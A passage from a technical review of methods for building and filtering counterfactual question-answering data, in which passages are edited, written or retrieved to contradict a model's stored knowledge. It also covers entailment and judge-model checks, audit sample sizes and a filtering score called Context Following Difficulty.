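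The instruction to replace the original answer where it occurs has a similar flaw. A model that followed it literally would still change "Chicago White Sox" to "Amritsar White Sox". A capable model will probably leave the team's name alone, but then "Chicago" remains in the passage, and a simple check for leftover answers will reject a good edit. Kehelella and Dutta filter the results before using them.

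### Writing a true passage first

Editing an existing passage is difficult partly because it can refer to the answer in many ways. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoid some of this difficulty by having a language model write a short, true passage about a known fact and then replacing the answer. Their dataset, ConFiQA, starts from Wikidata, which stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Kyiv, continent, Europe). They collected 30,295 triples, limited to 41 relations such as "capital", "author" and "employer". The triples cover 5,042 well-known entities, chosen so that models would probably remember the facts.

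For each triple, GPT-4 writes a passage of about 100 words on the subject that must mention the object. A program then replaces the object, its aliases and other forms of the word with those of another entity of the same type. For instance, when India becomes the United States, "Indian" becomes "American". Bi and colleagues have GPT-4 write the true passage first because a model asked to write about a false fact may leave it out or contradict it.

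Their published examples show the limits of using a list of aliases to replace an answer. In a passage about the music for *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, the program replaces John Williams with Dan Romer as the composer but leaves "Williams' music" in the next sentence. It can also replace words that don't refer to the answer. In a passage about the Indian film *Gully Boy*, "Set in the streets of Mumbai" becomes "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", probably because the program treated the word "in" as India's country code, IN. And since the program searches only for names of the answer, it leaves facts that depend on the answer unchanged. One passage places Kyiv in South America but still calls it the capital of Ukraine.

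Some of these errors affect the scoring. One question asks what position Angela Merkel held in the Christian Democratic Union (CDU). The altered passage makes her its "current UNICEF Goodwill Ambassador", but the next sentence still calls her the leader of the CDU. Mistral-7B answered that she was the leader. Bi and colleagues present this as a stubborn refusal to follow the passage, although the passage supports that answer.

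The passage written first can also be flawed. For the video game *God of War Ragnarök*, the altered passage should give the United Kingdom as the country of origin, but it says the game is *set* there, "specifically in the realms of Midgard and Asgard". The unaltered version presumably set it in the United States, which would be just as wrong. GPT-4 had to mention the object accurately, but it didn't have to state the relation that the question asks about. Llama-2-7B answered that the game came from the United States because its studio is in California. The passage names the studio, Sony Santa Monica, but doesn't state where the game was made, so this answer is at least as well supported as the label.

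### Chains of facts

Bi and colleagues also make questions that require chaining two, three or four facts. Each question names only the first entity and the relations, so the model has to work out the entities in between. For example, "What is the currency of the country of origin of *Gully Boy*?" requires finding the country, India, and then its currency, the rupee. They alter these chains in two ways, with 6,000 questions for each, and make another 6,000 about single facts.

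One version changes a single link in the chain and keeps the later links true. *Gully Boy* now comes from the United States, and a true passage about the United States gives its currency as the dollar. The model needs the altered passage for the first step but can answer the second from memory. The other version makes every link false. The English footballer Bobby Moore becomes an American citizen, and the American head of state becomes Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician. This version is a stricter test of reading because answering from memory gives the wrong result at each step.

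More altered links also mean more dependent facts to get wrong. In Moore's passage, he helps "the American national team" win the 1966 World Cup but still plays for West Ham. A model that fails on a chain may have relied on memory, failed to connect the steps, or been confused by inconsistencies like these, and the final answer alone doesn't show which.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CofCA*, rely on people to catch such errors. GPT-4 replaces names, noun phrases and other words throughout 300 Wikipedia passages, and machine translation into Chinese and back then changes the sentence structure. Reviewers check the grammar and search the internet to make sure that the new facts don't appear there. A language model then writes three questions for each passage, requiring two, three and four facts respectively, and breaks each one into single-fact questions. People also check the questions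 and whether the passage supports the answers. This yields 900 multi-fact questions and 2,700 single-fact ones.

The single-fact questions help locate errors. On two-step questions, GPT-4 got the final answer and both intermediate questions right 36.3% of the time. In another 8.0% of cases, it got the final answer right but at least one intermediate question wrong, which suggests that it guessed or took a shortcut.

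Wu and colleagues write new questions to fit the new passages, so their data doesn't meet the usual definition of a counterfactual example, in which the question stays the same. The new questions often have no original answer for the model to remember. This makes the data useful for testing whether a model can reason without relying on memory, but less useful for testing whether it follows a passage that contradicts its memory.

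### How far the edit should reach

The table shows the Curie passage after Warsaw is replaced with Vilnius or Lisbon, either by string substitution or by a minimal edit that also repairs facts that depend on the answer.

| Substitute | String substitution | Minimal edit with repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Vilnius | Marie Curie was born in Vilnius, then part of the Russian Empire, and studied at the city's clandestine Flying University. | Marie Curie was born in Vilnius, then part of the Russian Empire, and studied at a clandestine university in the city. |
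| Lisbon | Marie Curie was born in Lisbon, then part of the Russian Empire, and studied at the city's clandestine Flying University. | Marie Curie was born in Lisbon, then the capital of the Kingdom of Portugal, and studied at the city's Polytechnic School. |

Kehelella and Dutta's prompt, followed literally, would give the same passages as string substitution, because nothing else in the sentence depends on "Warsaw" grammatically.

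String substitution changes only one word in each passage. If a model answers "Warsaw" for the original and "Lisbon" for the altered version, that word must be the reason. But the altered passage puts Lisbon in the Russian Empire. The repaired Lisbon passage is more believable, but it differs from the original in three facts: the birthplace, the country and the school. A model might now answer "Lisbon" partly because the rest of the passage suggests Portugal. If it answers "Warsaw", the builder can't tell which of the three changes is responsible.

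Other ways of handling the Flying University also have drawbacks. Changing "the city's" to "Warsaw's" would keep the statement about her studies true, but it would put the original answer back into the passage. Deleting everything after "Lisbon" would leave a single consistent sentence, but with nothing else to read, the passage would be much easier than the documents that a search step normally returns.

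Kehelella and Dutta offer a mathematical argument for small edits. They use counterfactual examples in distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Each passage corresponds to a point in a space of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. For a given question, each model has a boundary in this space, made up of the points where it considers the original and the substitute equally likely. Suppose both models give the original answer for the original passage and the substitute for the altered one. Then both boundaries must pass somewhere between those two points. If no pair of passages is more than α apart, and every point on either boundary is within ε of a place where some pair crosses it, then

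greatest distance between the two boundaries ≤ α + ε

Smaller edits reduce α, which forces the student's boundary closer to the teacher's. But the proof assumes that the student already agrees with the teacher on every pair, which is what the training is supposed to achieve. Changing fewer words also doesn't necessarily move the passage's embedding less. Replacing Warsaw with Lisbon could move it further than a longer edit about Vilnius would. The experiments didn't compare small edits with large ones.

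Wu and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of heavier editing. They took another 300 passages from HotpotQA and tested six models on the originals, versions with the words replaced, and versions that had also gone through translation.

| Exact match | Original passages | After replacement | After replacement and translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78.4% | 71.6% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4 | 71.4% | 65.6% | 63.5% |
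| GPT-3.5 | 64.6% | 60.7% | 57.9% |

The other three models showed the same pattern. The drop after replacement is consistent with memory having helped before, although the questions also changed at this stage and may have become harder. The further drop of 2 to 3 points after translation is more difficult to explain, because translation isn't supposed to change any facts. Wu and colleagues point out that passages with only the words replaced keep the original sentence structure, which the models may have recognized. Translation could equally have introduced errors or made the text harder to follow. Either way, a model's score on heavily edited passages depends on more than whether it answers from the changed fact.

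The chromosome passage contradicts itself, because a reader who knows no biology can add 23 and 23 and get 46. The edit has to remove contradictions like this, since they give the model a reason in the text to reject the label. The simplest fix is to choose 48 as the substitute and change both 23s to 24. The Lisbon passage is internally consistent and gives a single birthplace, so it conflicts only with what the reader knows about the world. Counterfactual examples conflict with world knowledge by design, so an extra conflict of this kind is a flaw but doesn't make the label wrong.

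## Writing a new passage, or finding a real one

An edited passage still contains facts that fit the original answer, and someone has to find and repair them. A builder can avoid this by having a language model write a new passage around a wrong answer, or by finding a real passage and writing a new question for it.

### Collecting a model's own mistakes

Köksal and colleagues call their method Hallucination Augmented Recitations, after hallucinations, the fluent falsehoods that language models produce. They prompt PaLM 2-L to answer TriviaQA questions, without requesting falsehoods, and then use filters to select wrong answers that are supported by the passages it generates.

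1. Recite. The prompt shows five questions, each with a true passage and the correct answer, followed by a new question. The model writes a passage and then an answer based on it. It does this 24 times per question and gives about three different answers on average.
2. Remove correct answers. Comparing strings removes more than 30% of the recitations but misses correct answers in another form, such as "7,001,818,322" for "7 billion". PaLM 2-L therefore compares each remaining answer with the true one, without seeing the passage. This removes more than 45% of what is left.
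3. Remove unsupported answers. PaLM 2-L judges whether the passage supports the answer, and a program drops the pair if the probability of "yes" is below 0.5. This removes more than half of the rest.

At most 19% of the recitations pass all of these filters. Köksal and colleagues then keep only the best-supported passage for each question, which leaves a dataset of 19,327 examples called CF-TriviaQA. TriviaQA has about four times as many questions, so each finished example requires nearly 100 recitations.

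The last filter removes answers that no reader of the passage would give. For example, when asked which African country uses the shilling, the model wrote about the British shilling and answered "UK". An entailment model scored the dataset's support at 0.65 out of 1 before this filter and 0.77 in the final version, so some weak pairs probably remain.

The second step can also keep a true answer as counterfactual, because it compares each recitation only with TriviaQA's answer. For example, Niger and Tunisia both border Algeria and Libya, but the only accepted answer to one question is Tunisia. The recited passage supports Niger, so the example counts as counterfactual although its label is true.

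A mistake in a recited passage may also be the answer that PaLM 2-L has stored, in which case the passage doesn't conflict with that model's stored answer. Köksal and colleagues train T5 models, which may have stored a different answer.

### What the false answers contribute

Köksal and colleagues fine-tuned T5-3B on three datasets and measured token F1 on TriviaQA and on six datasets that it had not trained on.

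| Training data | TriviaQA | Average of the six others |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: human-written passages, true answers | 85.2 | 62.4 |
| F-TriviaQA: model-written passages, true answers | 83.3 | 63.6 |
| CF-TriviaQA: model-written passages, wrong answers | 81.7 | 65.7 |

The gain from 62.4 to 65.7 could come from CF-TriviaQA's false answers or from its passages, which are cleaner than TriviaQA's. F-TriviaQA, in the middle row, separates these effects by keeping recitations with correct answers, applying the same support filter, and matching the size of CF-TriviaQA. Synthetic text accounts for 1.2 points of the gain, which leaves 2.1 points for the false answers.

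This split is approximate. Only about 10,000 questions had both a usable correct recitation and a usable wrong one, so F-TriviaQA takes its other 9,000 or so from questions that CF-TriviaQA doesn't contain. PaLM 2-L answered those correctly, so they may be easier. The split also varies between datasets. On Natural Questions, the false answers account for 3.5 of the 4.7 points gained. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the false answers added nothing, since F-TriviaQA scored slightly higher than CF-TriviaQA (70.2 against 69.5).

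The score on TriviaQA itself fell from 85.2 to 81.7, as Köksal and colleagues expected from training on answers that contradict that dataset. But more than half of this drop also occurs with F-TriviaQA, whose answers are true. Training on TriviaQA and CF-TriviaQA together avoided the drop, with scores of 85.3 on TriviaQA and 65.3 on the other datasets.

Counterfactual data improved T5 models of every size from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, with relative gains of 4.5–8.0%. Using a weaker model, PaLM 2-S, to write the passages gave no worse results. It makes more mistakes than PaLM 2-L, so it produced about 31,000 usable examples, and a sample the size of CF-TriviaQA gave an average of 66.0 on the six other datasets. PaLM 2-L still did the filtering, so this result supports using a cheaper model only for the writing.

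All the test passages were unaltered and had true answers, so the experiment measures how well the models read unfamiliar material. A model could score higher without becoming more likely to follow a passage that contradicts its memory.

### Writing against a known answer

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, first find out what a model has stored and then have a passage written against it:

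1. The model answers a question without a passage and adds a paragraph of supporting background. Refusals drop out, but wrong answers stay, because the model has stored those too.
2. A program puts a different answer into a short claim, such as "Néma is the capital of Kingdom of France". ChatGPT writes evidence for the claim, under a prompt that allows invented content but asks for realism.
3. An entailment model checks that both texts support their answers.
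4. The model sees its own paragraph and answers again. If its answer changes, the question drops out, because the model's belief was not firm. This happened for 2.3% of Llama2-70B's answers and 16.6% of Vicuna-33B's.

The procedure started with 14,267 questions from PopQA, a dataset built from Wikidata that includes many obscure subjects. It left 9,544 questions for GPT-4 and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B.

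Xie and colleagues also applied string substitution to the models' own paragraphs. In one resulting text, London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument, but ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." The models, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, often kept their original answers when given swapped paragraphs like this, but usually switched when given newly written passages. With two newly written passages, the memorization ratio was 1.7% for Vicuna-7B, 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2. The 29.5% that Longpre and colleagues measured with swapped passages isn't directly comparable, because they let a fine-tuned T5 answer freely, while Xie and colleagues used multiple choice.

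Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, also compares the two papers. He reports that models kept 47% of their answers in the older work and followed 96% of passages in the newer, and attributes the "49-percentage-point gap" to coherence. But this subtracts a rate of keeping answers from a rate of following passages. If the older work's models followed the passage whenever they didn't keep their answer, they followed it 53% of the time, and the gap would be 43 points. The two papers also tested different models, so the comparison within Xie and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence.

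Even there, the passages differ in more than coherence. If a model's stored answer was wrong, the new passage supports the true one. For example, one model answered that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage written to contradict it credits Otto Preminger, who did produce it. ChatGPT got 44.4% of the PopQA questions wrong without a passage, so many of the written passages were probably true. A random swap almost never produces a true answer. The models may therefore follow written passages partly because some of the same facts appeared in their training data.

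When the models received a passage for each answer, the memorization ratio rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. This suggests that leftover support for the original answer in an edited passage could make models return to that answer much more often.

### Fluency, repetition and detail

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 newer models and found that replacing a one-sentence falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) made every model give the false answer more often. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

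Length alone doesn't explain this. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, the rate at which Pythia-2.8B followed the sentence rose from 29% to 93%, but Qwen3-4B's rate fell by 28 points and a Ministral model's by 39. Repetition is a more likely explanation, since a fluent passage often makes its claim more than once. With the falsehood stated twice, every Pythia model followed it between 85% and 97% of the time.

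*Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of repetition and added detail separately. Models chose between their earlier answer, the contradicting answer and "uncertain". The table shows how often they kept their earlier answer on Natural Questions.

| Evidence for the other answer | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
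| One sentence | 50.0% | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| The same sentence three times | 17.3% | 22.1% | 11.8% |
| The sentence and two paraphrases | 11.3% | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| Three sentences with added detail | 39.9% | 13.3% | 11.5% |
| The sentence and two sentences of detail | 28.7% | 9.5% | 8.3% |

Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing works better than adding detail. The difference is large for GPT-4, but for the other two models, one plain sentence followed by detail worked as well as paraphrases. The last two rows cover slightly fewer questions. Claude 3.5 rarely kept its own answer after one sentence, but it chose "uncertain" 41.6% of the time, and the memorization ratio would leave out those responses.

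They also measured how firmly each model had stored its answer. The model answers seven paraphrases of a question, and another model groups the answers that agree. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

memory strength = Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The result is 0 if all seven answers agree, about −0.68 if they split four to three, and −1.95 if they all differ. Models kept their answers more often when the memory was stronger. This limits what we can conclude about well-known facts from Xie and colleagues' results. When a single sentence contradicted its answer, GPT-4 kept that answer on 50.0% of the Natural Questions items but only 13.3% of the PopQA items, which tend to concern less familiar subjects.

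Models can follow a passage that isn't fluent. Chen and colleagues trained a system to read many passages at once and found memorization ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA with swapped passages. For some newer models, a single sentence is enough. Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before each of 450 PopQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%, so better writing can hardly raise those rates. It might help more with Llama 4 Maverick, which followed 94.7% of the sentences about the least popular subjects but 72.0% of those about the most popular.

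### Keeping real text and changing the question

*Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* describes a method called Retrieve-Generate-Filter (RGF), which uses existing passages unaltered. For each question in Natural Questions, a search system finds other Wikipedia passages and picks a possible answer from each. RGF keeps the answers that differ from the accepted ones. A T5 model writes 15 questions for each remaining passage and answer, and six other T5 models try to answer them. RGF keeps a question if at least five of the six models give the intended answer. For each original question, it then selects the remaining question that differs from the original by the fewest words.

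The search produces variety that would be hard to get from handwritten rules. For a question about who wrote *The Treasure of the Sierra Madre*, it also finds passages about the film adaptation and about a battle in the Sierra de las Cruces. But the filter is weak. It discards only about 5% of the questions, and 30% of the examples checked by hand had faults before filtering, compared with 25% afterwards.

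Adding 90,000 of these examples to 90,000 ordinary ones raised a T5 model's exact match on BioASQ from 35.9% to 42.9% and on HotpotQA from 50.6% to 53.4%. Its score on Natural Questions fell from 70.9% to 70.2%. Adding the same number of generated questions about random passages instead lowered the BioASQ score to 32.6%, so the gains didn't come simply from having more data. The model also got better at noticing changes in a question. Among pairs of similar questions from AmbigQA where it got the first right, it answered the second correctly 55.9% of the time, up from 51.7%.

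*CATfOOD* (Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych, 2023) uses larger language models to write the questions and answers, then trains a small model, RoBERTa-base, on the results. It retrieves passages with the same search system and gives each larger model one example. Some of the larger models write the question and answer together, and each produced about 50,000 usable examples. Others write the question first and answer it in a second step, and each produced about 70,000. In hand checks of 50 examples per method, fewer than 5% of those from LLaMA and Flan-UL2 were faulty, compared with about 20% for RGF.

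RoBERTa-base, trained on SQuAD, gained an average of 2.9 points of exact match on six other datasets when Sachdeva and colleagues added RGF data. With their own data, it gained between 1.9 and 4.2 points, depending on which language model generated the data. They attribute the larger gains to questions that differ more from the originals, but more varied questions did not always bring larger gains. Flan-T5-XXL wrote some of the most varied questions but brought a gain of only 3.0 points, while LLaMA's were less varied and brought 4.1. The generating model's training data may also matter. GPT-NeoxT, whose data worked best overall, had been trained on medical papers, and its data gave the highest score on BioASQ.

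### Choosing between editing, writing and retrieving

| | Editing | Writing | Retrieving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Facts that fitted the original answer may remain | Usually good, but the model may invent sources and events | Good, because the text is real |
| Control | The builder chooses the answer and can see every changed word | The builder can choose the answer but not every detail | The answer depends on what the search finds |
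| Cost | Almost nothing for string substitution; at least one model call for a minimal edit | One call per passage, or nearly 100 recitations per example in Köksal and colleagues' method | A search, many candidate questions and several models to check them |
| Signs that the passage is false | Contradictions and misplaced facts | Insistent wording and unlikely claims | None, if the source is accurate |
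| Conflict with a correct stored answer | Yes | Yes | Usually none, because the new answer is true |

The last row rules out RGF and *CATfOOD* for anyone who wants to train or test context-faithfulness directly.

In practice, the line between editing a passage and writing a new one is less clear. *Why So Gullible?* (2023) compares passages altered by GPT-4 with entity swaps and finds that GPT-4 made four kinds of change: replacing the answer with one that fitted the text, making a few other small edits, adding sentences to justify the new answer, and rewriting most of the passage.

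A passage's style can also reveal that a model wrote it. ChatGPT's passage about Néma cites an official government website and ends by saying that "there is no doubt". Another begins "Contrary to popular belief" and claims that snow is black, then explains why it looks white. Encyclopedias seldom use this argumentative style. If every false passage in a training set has this style and every true one comes from Wikipedia, a model could learn to follow the passage only when it sounds model-written.

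Köksal and colleagues' results give some reassurance, because their model trained only on synthetic passages and still improved on human-written ones. But those test passages were true, so a model trained this way might still ignore a false passage written in an encyclopedic style. A sensible precaution is to have the language model that writes the false passages also write true ones, using the same prompt, so that style doesn't predict whether the answer is false.

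## Checking the pairs before they are used

Every way of making pairs produces some faulty ones. No single check finds every fault, so it makes sense to run the easy checks on every pair first and the more laborious ones only on the pairs that pass.

| Check, from cheap to costly | Error it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| String search | The original answer survives, or the substitute is missing | A later sentence still gives Warsaw as Curie's birthplace |
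| Comparison with other correct answers and aliases | The label is true | "Poland" replaces "Warsaw" |
| Entailment model | The passage mentions the substitute without answering the question | "Curie left Vilnius to study in Paris" |
| Judge model | A reader can work out a second answer | The label is 2 chromosomes, but the passage describes two sets of 23 |
| Human reader | The text is absurd or clumsy, or the models share a blind spot | "The Amritsar White Sox" |

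### String checks and known answers

A program can confirm that the passage changed, that it contains the substitute answer, and that it no longer contains the original answer or its aliases. Passages written by a language model also need to be searched for formatting faults and for refusals such as "I'm sorry...". *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) describes a filter for these outputs, which are rare but can't form a valid pair.

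A pair that fails a string search can still be good. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write passages supporting wrong answers to school science questions, and only 68.9% of the passages contained the answer phrase. Some of these answers are whole statements, such as "Wood is magnetic", which a passage can support in other words. A missing substitute is a good reason to discard the pair if the answer is a short name, but if the answer is longer, it's better to pass the pair on to the next check.

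The substitute also has to be wrong. Comparing it with the dataset's accepted answers misses correct answers that the dataset doesn't list, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, also checked their plausible substitutes with thirteen language models. They kept a substitute only if none of the models marked it as correct. This rule is strict, but rejected substitutes are easy to replace. It can still let through a correct answer that none of the models recognizes.

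### Using an entailment model

An entailment model estimates whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. To check an altered passage, a builder turns the question and the new answer into a statement, such as "Marie Curie was born in Vilnius", and does the same with the original answer, Warsaw. The altered passage should support only the first statement.

Ju and colleagues left this step out of *Faithfulness-QA* and list it as future work. The step would probably catch many passages that name the substitute in the wrong role. It is less likely to catch the chromosome error, because the model would have to add 23 and 23 to recognize that the passage supports 46.

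### "If" and "only if"

A general language model acting as a judge can follow more detailed instructions. Ming and colleagues had theirs check that the passage supports the new answer (the "if" condition) and supports no other answer (the "only if" condition). In one of their examples, a passage states that a branch floats because wood is magnetic. If the passage also mentioned that wood is buoyant, it would meet the first condition but fail the second.

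They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge because it was fast and cheap, and they report that it agreed with GPT-4o more than 95% of the time. This agreement is limited evidence that the judge was reliable, because GPT-4o had written the passages and two models from the same company may miss the same faults.

A prompt for the judge could look like this:

> The passage below comes from a fictional world in which some facts differ from ours. Go only by what the passage states. Do not correct it.
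>
> Question: {question}
> Passage: {passage}
> Answer A: {substitute answer}
> Answer B: {original answer}
>
> Reply yes or no to each item. After every yes, copy the words in the passage that justify it.
>
> 1. Does the passage support A as the answer to the question?
> 2. Does it support B, under any name?
> 3. Does it support any other answer?
> 4. Could a reader work out a different answer from other details, such as dates or sums?
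> 5. Does the passage contradict itself on this point?
> 6. Is any sentence ungrammatical or meaningless?

The builder keeps a pair if the reply to item 1 is yes and the replies to items 2 to 5 are no. Item 1 tests the "if" condition, and the other items test "only if". Because the judge copies the words, a program can easily check its work by confirming that they occur in the passage.

### When the judge knows the true answer

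A judge has parametric knowledge too, and a counterfactual passage contradicts it by design. Lee and colleagues measured how much this matters in a simpler task. They gave each judge a question, a reference answer and a sentence to grade against the reference. In the hardest condition, both the reference and the sentence gave the same wrong answer, so the right verdict was "correct". These are the results on Natural Questions:

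| Right verdicts | Random substitute | Plausible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 99.6% |

On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's figure for random substitutes was only 14.0%.

Prompting helped only partly. GPT-4o's overall accuracy on Natural Questions was 37.3 points lower with random substitutes as the reference than with the original answers. An instruction to rely only on the reference reduced this gap to 22.5 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning widened it to 40.3, although it narrowed the gap for plausible substitutes from 13.0 to 8.1. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which the reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and GPT-4o had overridden the reference in all of them. In one, the reference and the graded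 sentence both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, but GPT-4o marked the sentence wrong on the grounds that the enemy should be Shere Khan.

Checking a passage is a different task, and a judge that reads a whole passage may do better than one given only a reference answer. But the likely error is that the judge falls back on its own knowledge and rejects good pairs, especially those with unlikely substitutes or well-known facts.

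Sun and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's grades with people's and found that the model tended to rely on its own knowledge. They suggest that stronger models may be worse, because GPT-5.2 had firm answers to the most questions and lost the most accuracy when passages contradicted those answers. Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-5 suggest the opposite and are more relevant here because they come from grading. At least among the models they tested, choosing a reasoning model as the judge mattered far more than rewording the prompt.

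Judges can also be too lenient. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which judges overlooked edits that should have mattered and accepted claims that the cited passage didn't support. A builder can measure both kinds of error by mixing in passages whose correct verdict is already known. Unaltered passages should support only the original answer, and passages without the key evidence should support neither answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) makes passages of the second kind by taking the altered passages in Bi and colleagues' dataset, removing or blurring only the information that supports the answer, and having people check the result. A judge that still finds support for the substitute answer in these passages is too lenient to use as a filter.

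### Human review, and an audit that couldn't fail

Human review is the most expensive check, so it usually covers only part of the data. Ming and colleagues had three paid workers vote on the pairs in their two other tasks, but relied on string matching for the counterfactual passages. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) allocates human review across its 5,781 examples according to how much each construction step can corrupt the labels. For sources with no synthetic text, reviewers read a random 10%. By the same reasoning, passages rewritten by a model warrant more review than simple name swaps with more carefully chosen substitutes.

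Ju and colleagues' audit of *Faithfulness-QA* shows how a sample can give false comfort. They drew 200 examples at random, and all 200 passed four automatic tests:

1. *The substitute is in the altered passage.* The filter had already required this of every example.
2. *The passage changed.* The filter had required this too.
3. *The original entity is gone.* The program had just replaced every occurrence of it.
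4. *The altered passage is between half and twice as long as the original.* Swapping one name of limited length in a paragraph will rarely break this rule.

A perfect score on these tests mostly confirms that the program ran as written. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't cover fluency or naturalness, and offer three printed examples as further evidence, but two of those are the flawed passages about Amritsar and the Maldives. The Maldives passage could have passed the audit's third test, because that test searches for the entity the program matched, not for the answer. The audit couldn't have sampled this passage, because it comes from the TriviaQA half of the dataset and all 200 samples came from the SQuAD half.

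Even a sound audit has a limit that depends on its size. If a share p of all examples is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in 200 random ones is

(1 − p)²⁰⁰

If 1.5% of the examples were faulty, a random sample of 200 would have about a 5% chance of containing no faulty ones. Finding no faults in such a sample therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.5%. In the 49,094 examples from SQuAD, that still allows for more than 700 faulty ones. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.5% takes about 600 examples with no faults. It applies only to faults that the reviewers would notice.

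### Context Following Difficulty

The checks so far examine the passage. Kehelella and Dutta add one that measures how a particular model responds to it. Their student model learns by imitating a teacher, so they want to keep only pairs on which the teacher follows the passage. Their score, Context Following Difficulty (CFD), has two parts.

The first part is a ratio of losses. The loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so a likely answer has a loss near zero. The ratio divides the teacher's loss on the substitute with the passage by its loss without the passage:

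loss ratio = loss(substitute | question, passage) / loss(substitute | question)

A low ratio means that the passage made the substitute much more likely. The second part, agreement, is the token F1 between the teacher's actual answer and the substitute. Then

CFD = loss ratio / (agreement + δ)

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower scores are better, and Kehelella and Dutta keep pairs that score 0.3 or less.

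The three cases below are invented and use the question about Curie's birthplace, with δ = 0.01. In the third, the substitute is Kraków, which the teacher has wrongly stored as her birthplace.

| | Valid pair | Passage ignored | Guessable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Vilnius | Vilnius | Kraków |
| Probability without the passage | 0.5% | 0.5% | 80% |
| Probability with the passage | 90% | 5% | 90% |
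| Loss ratio | 0.105 / 5.30 = 0.02 | 3.00 / 5.30 = 0.57 | 0.105 / 0.223 = 0.47 |
| Teacher's answer | Vilnius | Warsaw | Kraków |
| Agreement | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CFD | 0.02 | 57 | 0.47 |
| Decision | Keep | Reject | Reject |

Agreement alone would have let the guessable answer through. The loss ratio catches it because the passage hardly changed the teacher's prediction.

The ratio is a fragile safeguard, though. If the passage had raised the probability of Kraków to 95% instead of 90%, the loss would have fallen to 0.051 and the score to 0.23, and the pair would have passed. It's safer to reject any pair whose substitute matches the teacher's closed-book answer. Because token F1 gives partial credit, a pair can also be accepted when the teacher's answer is wrong but shares words with the substitute, if the loss ratio is low enough.

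CFD also can't show why a teacher's answer didn't follow the passage. In the middle column, the passage might be badly edited, or it might be clear and the teacher failed to use it.

### Results with the filter

Kehelella and Dutta compared student models trained only on ordinary examples with student models trained on half ordinary and half filtered counterfactual examples. The two training sets were the same size in each comparison, from 16 to 256 examples. The T5 student has 220 million parameters and the Qwen2.5 student has 1.5 billion. The table gives average F1 on ordinary questions from five datasets.

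| Training method | T5 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation (match the teacher's word probabilities) | 66.42 → 69.27 | 66.21 → 67.72 |
| Layer-wise (also match its internal layers) | 66.37 → 69.28 | 66.77 → 68.00 |
| Sequence-level (copy its written answers) | 68.63 → 70.52 | 67.16 → 67.88 |

On passages with randomly swapped answers, T5 reached an F1 of 66.72 after standard distillation on ordinary examples alone, and 69.55 when half the examples were counterfactual. For Qwen2.5, the same change raised F1 from 49.23 to 53.55.

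The comparison favours the counterfactual examples in one respect. Both training sets use the ordinary examples on which the teacher is least certain, and Kehelella and Dutta's own tests show that these make poor training material. Students averaged an F1 of 66 when trained on 100 of these examples, compared with 72 to 73 when trained on 100 on which the teacher was more certain. T5's exact match fell from 61.9% with 16 uncertain examples to 55.6% with 256. Replacing half of them might therefore have improved the results even if the replacements were not counterfactual.

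Comparing runs with the same number of ordinary examples avoids this problem. Adding 16 counterfactual examples to 16 ordinary ones raised T5's score from 61.9% to 64.2%, and adding 128 to 128 ordinary ones raised it from 56.1% to 59.5%. The gain was between 2 and 5 points in all four such comparisons. The counterfactual examples seem to help, but a builder who only wants better scores on ordinary questions might gain more by choosing easier ordinary examples.

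In the appendix, Kehelella and Dutta test the filter separately. T5 students generally improved more with filtered counterfactual examples than with unfiltered ones, most clearly with training sets of 32, 64 and 128 examples. The chart doesn't give exact figures, so it's hard to say how much of the total gain comes from filtering. They also varied the cut-off on TriviaQA. Gains were largest at 0.2 to 0.3 and shrank gradually above that, as more doubtful pairs got in. At 0.1, the strictest setting, there was almost no gain, perhaps because the remaining pairs were so easy for the teacher that the student had little to learn from them.

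### Filtering out the hard conflicts

Filtering questions by whether a model answers them correctly predates counterfactual training. *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (2019) has a trained model answer each machine-written question and keeps the question if the answer matches the intended one. The filter consistently improved the models trained on the data. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) reports that such a filter raised exact match by 7.2 points but also discarded questions with good answers. Writing two questions per answer, so that one might pass the filter, recovered about a point.

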